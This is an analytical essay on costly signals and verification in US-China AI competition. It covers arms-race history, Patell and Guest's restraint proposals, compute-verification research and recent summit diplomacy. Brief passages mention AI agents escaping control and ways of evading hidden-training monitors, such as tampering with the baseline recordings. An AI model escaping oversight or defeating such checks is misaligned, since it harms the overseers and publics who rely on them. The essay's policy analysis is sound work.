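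A good record may help more than a single gesture. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to put pressure on American forces if Washington refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and how China had treated Vietnam after an earlier deal over islands. Some respondents read that China had kept to the deal for five years, and others that it had made further demands.

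Respondents rated how believable they found China's promise on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.72 if China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 if it had kept the deal. A record of restraint therefore moved people from mild doubt to about even odds. It also made them about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand, but had no measurable effect on whether they believed its threat.

Greater Chinese power raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in its promise by about 0.2. The threat mattered more in this scenario, so people were more willing to give in to a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues point out that this might reverse for a country whose threats everyone already believes, because more power would then mainly make its promises less believable.

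The experiment is encouraging for governments that want to look both tough and trustworthy, because China gained credibility by keeping an old bargain without having to look any weaker. Bismarck tried to look both tough and trustworthy after Prussia defeated Austria and France. He took no territory from Austria and joined Germany to a network of treaties, which for a time helped keep France and Russia from allying against it. But his successors did not keep up the policy, and the alliance formed. The experiment also tested a narrower promise than rivals in an arms race need. China promised to leave the United States alone if it gave up some islands, and did not have to prove that it was generally peaceful. Ordinary citizens answering survey questions may not behave like presidents, although respondents who more closely resembled policymakers gave similar results.

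A leader could also try to make a commitment to restraint binding by announcing it publicly. This depends on voters punishing leaders who break their word, which political scientists call audience costs. Cebul and colleagues cite a model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus in which audience costs make assurances credible. They also cite a 2015 survey experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues, in which Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops, but disapproved more of one who threatened to intervene and then backed down. Public promises of restraint can therefore bind a leader somewhat, though probably less than public threats do.

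### Signals about nuclear programmes

Surveys measure what people believe, but the people answering them face no real danger. The conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann, 2015) looked at how governments behaved between 1945 and 2000 towards countries that could make the material for a nuclear bomb. Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium can supply power stations or weapons, so other governments have to guess what the plants are for.

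The paper considers three costly signals. Ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members accept inspections and promise not to build bombs, should suggest peaceful aims, as should investing heavily in nuclear power stations. A public statement by a leader or cabinet minister that the country will get the bomb should suggest the opposite. If other governments take these signals seriously, they should threaten or attack a country less often after it sends a peaceful signal and more often after it announces that it will get the bomb.

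A simple comparison shows this pattern. Countries that had ratified the treaty faced about 40 percent fewer military disputes, those with large investments in nuclear power faced nearly 30 percent fewer, and those that had announced a wish for the bomb faced about twice as many. But once Fuhrmann accounted for military power, distance, trade, past conflicts and other differences between countries, none of the three signals had a statistically significant link to disputes. The leader's past did have a significant link, with countries more likely to be targets if their leader had once been a rebel, perhaps because other governments expect former rebels to break rules.

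The result is a good reason not to assume that a signal will change a rival's behaviour just because it requires sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because Fuhrmann infers what governments thought from whether they started disputes. A government may be sure that its neighbour's reactors are peaceful and still quarrel with it over a border. It may also suspect that a neighbour wants a bomb and avoid a dispute so as not to give it another reason to build one. And a link that is not statistically significant may still exist. Fuhrmann's example of West Germany shows that a signal can work. Moscow and Washington worried about West Germany's nuclear intentions until it ratified the NPT in 1975, after which many observers in both capitals considered the matter settled.

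### One clear success and many other causes

Of the arms races described above, only the US-Soviet one ended after sustained restraint by one side, under Gorbachev. Scholars did not pick these cases at random, which makes the record less discouraging. They tend to study famous rivalries, so they are likely to miss neighbours who reassured each other before an arms race began. Knowing how the Cold War ended, however, makes Gorbachev's concessions look more convincing than they did in 1988.

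Bowen's wider study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States finds that American officials read five correctly. But recognising a sincere signal often did not change their view of Soviet aims. President Carter's officials came to believe that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was serious about a treaty limiting nuclear missiles, partly because he overruled his foreign minister at a 1979 summit to accept a limit on bombers. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the treaty was never ratified.

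The effect of restraint is also hard to judge, because governments choose when to offer it. They often do so when they are short of money, and a government that can't afford more weapons will slow down whether or not its rival believes its promises. Germany slowed down in 1913 without reassuring Britain. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev was short of money too, so part of what looks like successful reassurance may just have been one side running out of money.

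But money can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet economy was already in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, who kept up the arms race anyway. The change of leader mattered at least as much. This is compatible with explanations based on signalling, though some people treat the two as alternatives. Americans could not see directly that Gorbachev wanted something different from earlier Soviet leaders, and they learned it largely from what he gave up.

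## Costly signals of restraint in AI

Gorbachev made himself credible by giving up tanks and allies. A government that wants to reassure a rival about AI also has to give something up, but it can choose when to do so and whether good behaviour will let it recover the loss.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands, in which a leader suffers later for breaking their word, from sinking costs, in which a state bears the cost at once. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost, only two of which political scientists had named.

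| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| The sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Suppose a tenant wants to convince a landlord that he will look after a flat. He can pay a non-refundable fee (a sunk cost), agree to pay extra rent every month (an installment cost), accept a contract that charges him for any damage (tied hands), or hand over a deposit that he gets back if he leaves the flat in good order (a reducible cost). Once he has moved in, only the contract and the deposit give him a reason to be careful.

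Quek's examples are about resolve. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep, which Quek roughly estimates at $260 million a year, is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because their usefulness in a war offsets some of what the government spent on them. To show restraint, a government instead needs to spend money that it recovers by leaving its rival alone.

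Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war over some territory, and that the threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
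| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made the threat more believable only when they were reducible. The slight falls for the other kinds of cost could be due to chance. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable however the question describes the cost, but the average for these threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording evidently mattered a good deal, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Quek tested only threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

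### CSET's examples

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | Examples from AI | Has anyone done it since? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Yes, though some companies have fallen short of their commitments |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large investments in testing facilities | Partly, through binding rules in several places |
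| Installment | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for how data centres use their chips | Hardly at all |
| Reducible | More interpretable models, different design principles, work on investment standards | Research on interpretability is under way but immature |

Public commitments are the most common of these signals, and governments have added official pledges on military AI. These commitments have sometimes done little to constrain those who made them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading companies fell short of promises to invest in safety, rushed products out, and published safety frameworks that lacked commitments.

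Governments have also adopted some of the rules that CSET counted as sunk costs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites binding rules in China, the European Union and elsewhere on how companies may use generative AI, what they must disclose and how they must test it. A rival can learn little about a government's foreign policy from these rules, because even a government intent on conquest would want chatbots to be safe for its own citizens.

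Installment costs are mostly still proposals. One check would estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server, which would help to account for exported chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), nobody yet uses this for export control. Another check would use secure hardware to prove which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) says companies could do this within two or three years if a regulator required it, but notes that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document doing it.

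The interpretability example is the hardest to accept as a signal of restraint. A developer that pays to make its model interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it works, can recover the cost by selling a more reliable product. But an aggressive government can recover the cost too, so paying for interpretability, like joining safety research, is better evidence of caution than of peaceful aims. CSET was interested in intentions of all kinds, so it did not need to limit its list to signals that only a peaceful government would send.

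CSET also warns that a costly signal can fail to reassure anyone. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", with commitments to privacy and human rights, it may offend partners who don't share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy.

### A promise about much greater power

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask the narrower question of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call using the advantage this way "trampling". A government that expected America to trample it might start a war to prevent this, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Patell and Guest therefore see restraint as in the United States' own interest, because it would make such a war less likely. Their proposals don't require the country to slow down.

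They want the promise to come mainly from the American government, although companies are building the technology. The government might buy dangerous capabilities from the companies, and foreigners may not see much difference between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

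Patell and Guest identify two problems with making such a promise. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the rival wants to know how America will behave once it is vastly stronger, but America's behaviour today, when other countries can still resist it, may reveal little about that. Penalties may also become less effective. A fine worth 5 percent of American output would hurt now, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be worth half a percent.

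The other problem is type shift. In Kydd's model a benign player stays benign, but the United States elects a new president every four or eight years, and a president can also change his mind. A rival may suspect that even a sincerely peaceful government would become more aggressive as domination came within reach. No one in office has ever had that much power, so there is no record of how a government would behave with it.

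### Why an aggressive state will pay as much as a peaceful one

Suppose a war now would cost each side 10, and America expects to gain a decisive advantage if war is avoided. An aggressive America would then gain 100 by dominating its rival, while a restrained America would gain nothing. The rival will attack unless America shows restraint by burning some money.

A restrained America would burn up to 10 to avoid a war that would leave it 10 worse off. An aggressive America would burn up to 110, because it would avoid the same war and later gain 100. The aggressive America would burn any amount that the restrained one would, so the rival can't tell them apart. Burning money also gives America no reason to hold back once it has its advantage, because the money is already gone. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since America owes them whether or not it uses its advantage against anyone.

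In Kydd's model a suitable first step exists because a hostile player gives up more by cooperating than it can expect to gain from deception. Here the gain from deception is so large that a signal big enough to deter an aggressive America from sending it would also deter a restrained one. This result depends on Patell and Guest's assumption that war would be equally bad for both types. If a restrained America would lose 150 from war and an aggressive one only 10, burning 120 would show which type America was. But a rival would need some way of knowing how much each type would lose, and the American public would need to tolerate burning that much.

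Tying hands works better in principle. Suppose America incurs a penalty only if it tramples its rival, and an aggressive America would gain 100 by doing so. A penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 ahead, but a penalty above 100 would leave it worse off. Both types would then make the promise and keep it. The rival still can't tell which type it faces, because both behave the same way (a pooling outcome), but it no longer needs to know, since neither type will trample it.

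It is hard to see who would impose a penalty that large. Voters seldom punish leaders for being tough on an adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage could do without the deals that other governments might refuse it. Patell and Guest think America would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering and being admired, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

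A deposit doesn't rely on anyone's outrage, because somebody else already holds the money. But it would have to be at least as large as what America could gain by dominating its rival, or an aggressive America would forfeit it.

Even a sufficient penalty may not last. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if it were trampled and 10 if it went to war. It then prefers war once the chance of being trampled exceeds 10 divided by 200, or 5 percent. Suppose also that the rival is certain America will get a decisive advantage, and thinks each presidential election has a 2 percent chance of producing a winner who ignores the penalty and tramples it. After two elections the total risk is about 4 percent, so the rival still prefers peace. After three it is nearly 6 percent, and the rival attacks. Patell and Guest note that the rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last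 only until then.

### What Washington could do soon

Patell and Guest begin with measures that need no technical breakthrough, though they don't expect any one of them to be enough. Diplomacy is the easiest. Private assurances are cheap talk, but American officials who meet their Chinese counterparts regularly can find out whether anyone believes them and whether China is considering an attack. Regular meetings also help with the type shift problem, because if a new administration doesn't repeat its predecessor's assurances, the omission will be obvious. Diplomats can also point to benefits that a rival would share, such as cures for diseases. The danger is that the United States learns too late that nobody believed its assurances.

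Patell and Guest make the more unusual suggestion that American AI systems should be designed to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers would write this into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest think the refusals would send a signal even if people could easily get around them.

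The signal would be fairly weak. Training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and anyone with a copy of the model can easily retrain it to stop refusing. Beijing could read the published specification but couldn't see which model the Pentagon was running. Patell and Guest would strengthen the signal by requiring a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever somebody removes the safeguard, and limits on who may use the altered model. Removing the clause openly would then warn other countries, somewhat as buying offensive weapons does, though an aggressive government would probably prefer to remove it secretly.

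Institutional rules are the most useful near-term measure against the type shift problem, because a law can outlast the president who signs it. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress a larger role in any decision to strike first. The Constitution already gives Congress the power to declare war, but administrations have argued that they didn't need its approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

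A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A new law with the same wording could miss an attack with AI-designed weapons, which might disarm a rival in an afternoon with no soldiers involved. Patell and Guest also worry that most of Congress might never find out about a covert operation. A president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before one begins, but can limit this to eight senior members or delay it. They suggest narrowing these exceptions and ending a similar one for the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes.

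Another suggestion is to appoint people with records of restraint. This is a weaker measure, since foreigners may not notice the appointment and the appointee may change.

Such rules can backfire. If the Pentagon announces strict limits on weapons derived from AI, a rival may conclude that the weapons are on their way. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk. The rules also restrain a president only if Congress wants to use them, and a Congress elected on promises to win the AI race might not. Support from members of both parties would make the rules better evidence of restraint, because a rival could then expect them to survive the next election.

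### Deposits, locks and guarantees

Patell and Guest's more speculative measures go far beyond anything Washington would now consider. One is escrow, in which a third party holds the deposit. If the United States got its money back after a fixed number of years, it could wait until then to attack, so the deposit has to stay in place while remaining useful to it. They suggest that the United States could put a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

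Nobody knows how large such a deposit would have to be, and powerful AI might make any politically possible amount trivial. America could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or hand over things that AI can't make more of, such as famous historical artefacts. A powerful America might also take the deposit back by force. It would have to do this while attacking its rival, before the host could destroy the chips, which would make the attack harder, but perhaps not much harder.

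Automatic degradation would not need the third party. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would shut down something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres. The nuclear deal with Iran was similar, because one participant's complaint would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But an enemy might try to trigger the shutdown by faking such a strike.

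All these measures make trampling less attractive. A foreclosure guarantee, as Patell and Guest call it, would make trampling impossible, so neither the size of the temptation nor the character of the next president would matter. One example is a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack. Patell and Guest call such weapons active shields, and note that they would have to make up most of America's arsenal and be hard for either side to fool. A simpler version is a missile that switches itself off when it enters a particular country's airspace.

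America could also try to guarantee that its AI systems lacked the most threatening abilities or would always refuse to use them. But an AI that is good at science in general can help invent weapons, and one that refused all research with military uses would be much less valuable. An AI that refused could also help build a successor that didn't. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to carry over to every new generation in a form that the developers couldn't remove.

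A guarantee that nobody can remove seriously conflicts with safety, because it takes away part of people's ability to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, which many researchers want to keep. America might therefore reassure a rival that it won't be conquered, but make an accident more likely. A rival that feared the technology more than it feared America would be right to object.

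### How much reassurance is enough?

The hardest case for these measures is a rival that is certain America will get a decisive advantage and will want to use it to dominate them. Patell and Guest point out that real governments are much less sure. America can dominate its rival this way only if a decisive advantage is possible, America gets one, and it wants to use it for that purpose.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 0.3, the chance that America would then get it at 0.5, and the chance that America would use it at 0.4. The danger is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold for a strike in the example above. If diplomacy and a war powers law halve the chance of use to 0.2, the danger falls to 3 percent and the rival doesn't strike. It would tolerate any chance of use up to one in three.

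The best argument in *Demonstrating Restraint* is that individually weak measures can together prevent a war if they move a rival across a threshold, even if they don't answer every doubt. But the benefit can disappear even if American intentions don't change. If AI progress doubles the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible, from 0.3 to 0.6, the danger returns to 6 percent. A clumsy signal might have the same effect. Suppose new rules about AI weapons lower the chance of misuse from 0.4 to 0.3, but raise the rival's estimate of the chance that such weapons are possible from 0.3 to 0.5. The danger then rises to 7.5 percent.

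Preventing a war is also easier than slowing a race. At 3 percent, the rival's expected loss is still 6 (3 percent of 200). It would not accept a loss of 10 from a war to avoid this, but it would accept a loss of 4 from a faster AI programme if that removed the danger. With these numbers, reassurance gives the rival a reason to slow down only if it brings the danger below 2 percent. Patell and Guest's measures may therefore stop a rival from bombing data centres while it goes on building its own.

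### Checking without giving away secrets

A rival has more reason to believe a promise it can check. A promise to pause training is easier to check than a promise not to dominate anyone, because inspectors can try to find out what chips are doing but can't check what a future president will intend. AI is still hard to inspect. The missile treaty that Gorbachev signed in 1987 allowed inspectors to tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent measurement for dangerous AI. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that uranium enriched for a bomb differs physically from reactor fuel, but computations leave no physical traces on a chip. Nuclear inspectors can also decide how often to visit by estimating how long a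 country would need to make enough uranium for a weapon, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to schedule inspections that way.

Closer inspection would help, but a country that opens its data centres risks exposing its models and methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an extreme version of this trade-off. If countries kept the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch.

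The methods that are ready now mostly make the trade-off worse. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, hope that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspections could start today, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. But physical access is what a nervous government least wants to give. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying, which need little new technology. The reliability of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

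Better technology might let a country prove that it is keeping a promise without showing how its AI works. Zero-knowledge proofs would do this mathematically, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say these proofs still take too much computing power for most uses in AI. Cankaya and colleagues propose a more practical method based on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work out the data from the code.

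One proposed device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and send inspectors a hash of everything that passed through. The inspectors could later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the original data to a separate secure facility. The facility would check that the data matched the hashes and that the declared work could have produced the data. The inspectors would not see the data, and the operator could watch the line to make sure they received only hashes. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would expose it 96 percent of the time, however large the data centre.

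The design also avoids any processor that both countries would have to trust, because either country might have hidden something in it. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very cheap for arms control. The method also needs guards or cameras to make sure no data leave by another route, and researchers are still working on how to replay an AI's computations exactly.

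Some verification methods have already worked in an experiment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip. The chip was supposed to be idle or answering requests, but at times it was secretly training a model. Without access to the model or its data, the sensor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

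This is encouraging, but the experiment used one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. An operator could also tamper with the earlier recording of permitted work that the method compares with the chip's current. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into half an hour of that recording could stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training, without setting off any alarms.

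Research from 2025 and 2026 has therefore eased the trade-off more in principle than in practice. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect countries to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers have built them and seriously tried to break them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying the checks out in export controls. That would give governments some experience with them before relying on them in a treaty, though China might not want its first experience of verification to be as the target of American controls.

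None of these devices can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this the weakest part of the proposed agreements. It cites a public catalogue that located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although the search was limited to large sites and intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Other public records trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, which leaves hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, with no known owner.

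Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like any other building. If better methods let a country train a dangerous system with a tenth of the chips it needs today, the training site could be small enough for satellites to miss. New chips are easier to track because only a handful of factories can make them. Two governments that wanted a verifiable pause would do well to start counting chips at those factories now, while training a dangerous system still requires a data centre that is hard to hide.

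## Signals between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China have made statements about human control of weapons and agreed to warn each other of accidents. They have not yet promised each other anything about AI that an inspector could check, and neither has offered to slow its AI development.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and American officials had publicly urged China to match it. The two governments had held talks on AI risks in Geneva that May, but did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

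AI came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, was more doubtful about the dialogue channels the leaders had announced.

### Two accounts of each summit

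In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that the plan included an emergency line, and that the two sides hoped to agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control.

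The presidents approved the plan but spoke about it differently. Xi told Trump on arrival that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good (Xinhua, *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The table compares what each side made public. The September entries come from the White House wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry's list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Shenzhen entries come from Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and the Chinese summary in Xinhua's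 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| September: next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| September: incidents | They agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |
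| Shenzhen: human control | Trump and Xi agreed that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Shenzhen: next steps | Another meeting in mid-December | An action plan for "strategic stability" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are limited to machines far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's official list, published the next day, called the technology AI throughout.

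The name itself hardly matters, but it is a reason for caution about Shenzhen. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Xinhua did not mention it, and Beijing has not confirmed it. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua presented it as something Xi urged, not something the two presidents had agreed on. China may have agreed in private and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a general remark as a specific promise.

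### Has the dialogue met?

The United States and China have met once for the AI dialogue under their trade consultations, in New York in September. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described it as the first such dialogue. The 2024 Geneva meeting was outside that framework. A second meeting was due in November. Nine days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

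Neither government appears to have announced that a November session took place. On 24 November, after the presidents had gone home, the Chinese news outlet Caixin ran an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. If they held no exchange at all, they missed the only deadline in the September agreement.

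The channel for incidents is even less defined. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Chinese commentators had noticed the same gaps. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* a Chinese negotiator's explanation that time had been very short in September and the details were left for November. The account said the two sides should settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to.

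The choice of negotiators also limits what the dialogue can achieve. Bessent and He run the trade talks, so they know about chips and tariffs, but neither has authority over the military. The two militaries have agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it could easily stop if they break down.

### Promises a hostile government would also make

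The 2024 nuclear statement is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because even a government planning to attack its rival would not want a software fault to start a nuclear war. The statement does suggest that both governments fear at least one use of AI, which matters because a government that thinks the technology is safe has less reason to hold back.

A country could also easily hide that it had broken the promise, because no foreigner can inspect the software in a nuclear command centre. The promise covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system sorts the radar data, concludes that missiles are on the way and recommends a response, and a president has eight minutes to accept or reject it. A human would make the decision, as promised, but would have little chance to make it independently. Lonergan sees a risk to stability in the growing use of AI in two nuclear powers' military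 decision-making, and that risk exists even if humans make every launch decision.

The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen is broader, and he gave more than one version of it. In the widest version, humans would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor can't react in time. In the narrowest version, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could keep that promise by having a general order an invasion and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets.

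A hostile government could accept the narrow version while giving up almost nothing, because generals like to decide when wars start and the Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army itself. The wide version would require a real sacrifice from a country that hoped to win with autonomous weapons, so it would be better evidence of restraint if anyone could verify it. But the same drone can attack with or without human approval depending on its software, which an operator can change overnight.

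Neither agreement includes a penalty, so a government caught cheating would only be embarrassed and find it harder to get its next promise believed. That may be enough to deter a breach in peacetime, when the stakes are low, but probably not in a war over Taiwan, with communications jammed and pilots dying.

### Rules each country makes for itself

Each government has also made unilateral statements about military AI. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. It does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can waive the review if the military need is urgent. In 2023 Washington also launched a political declaration on the responsible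 military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though China has not.

The directive is a somewhat better signal than a speech because it is public and sets rules for American officers. If the Pentagon repealed it, Beijing would know at once. But a secret waiver would be much harder to notice, and a secretary who wanted faster autonomous weapons could rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The talk of military AI "dominance" in Hegseth's January strategy gives Chinese readers reason to wonder how long the present rules will last.

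At UN talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have affected few that any army wanted. To qualify, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn new behaviour on its own, among other things. A government with aggressive plans could comfortably have made the same proposal and gained some credit for it among countries that wanted a real ban.

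Lonergan notes that China, in a 2021 position paper, recognised that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine mutual trust. This concern is close to the fear that drives a security dilemma. China has since proposed general principles for governing AI and, in 2025, a new international organisation based in Shanghai. These proposals would give China more influence over the rules, so a government that wanted influence more than safety would make them too.

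Americans tend to discount these papers as public relations, and Chinese officials can discount the American declaration for the same reason. Each country prefers a forum that it leads, so refusing to join the other's is poor evidence of bad intentions.

### A hotline for AI

Lonergan prefers to evaluate the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent or helps them communicate. Such a measure can lower the risk of an accidental war even if both sides keep arming. She thinks it is a mistake to judge the agreement as arms control. It would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no enforcement or verification.

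The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

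Johnson's message was cheap talk, but a hostile president would have gained little by lying, since the Soviets could soon see where the aircraft went. The message was also useful no matter how much Moscow distrusted American aims in general. A hotline works best when the sender has a simple fact to convey and both sides lose if the receiver gets it wrong. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack.

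A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an even closer match. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Both knew fairly well what such an accident would look like, but the term "AI incident" has no agreed meaning. It could cover anything from a chatbot that helps with a cyberattack to a model that copies itself onto foreign servers.

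Another difference is that a nuclear accident is hard to conceal for long. In 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had admitted the accident. An AI model that misbehaves inside a company's data centre may leave no trace that a foreign government can detect. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies run most advanced AI, so Washington can't warn Beijing of an accident that an American company hasn't reported to it.

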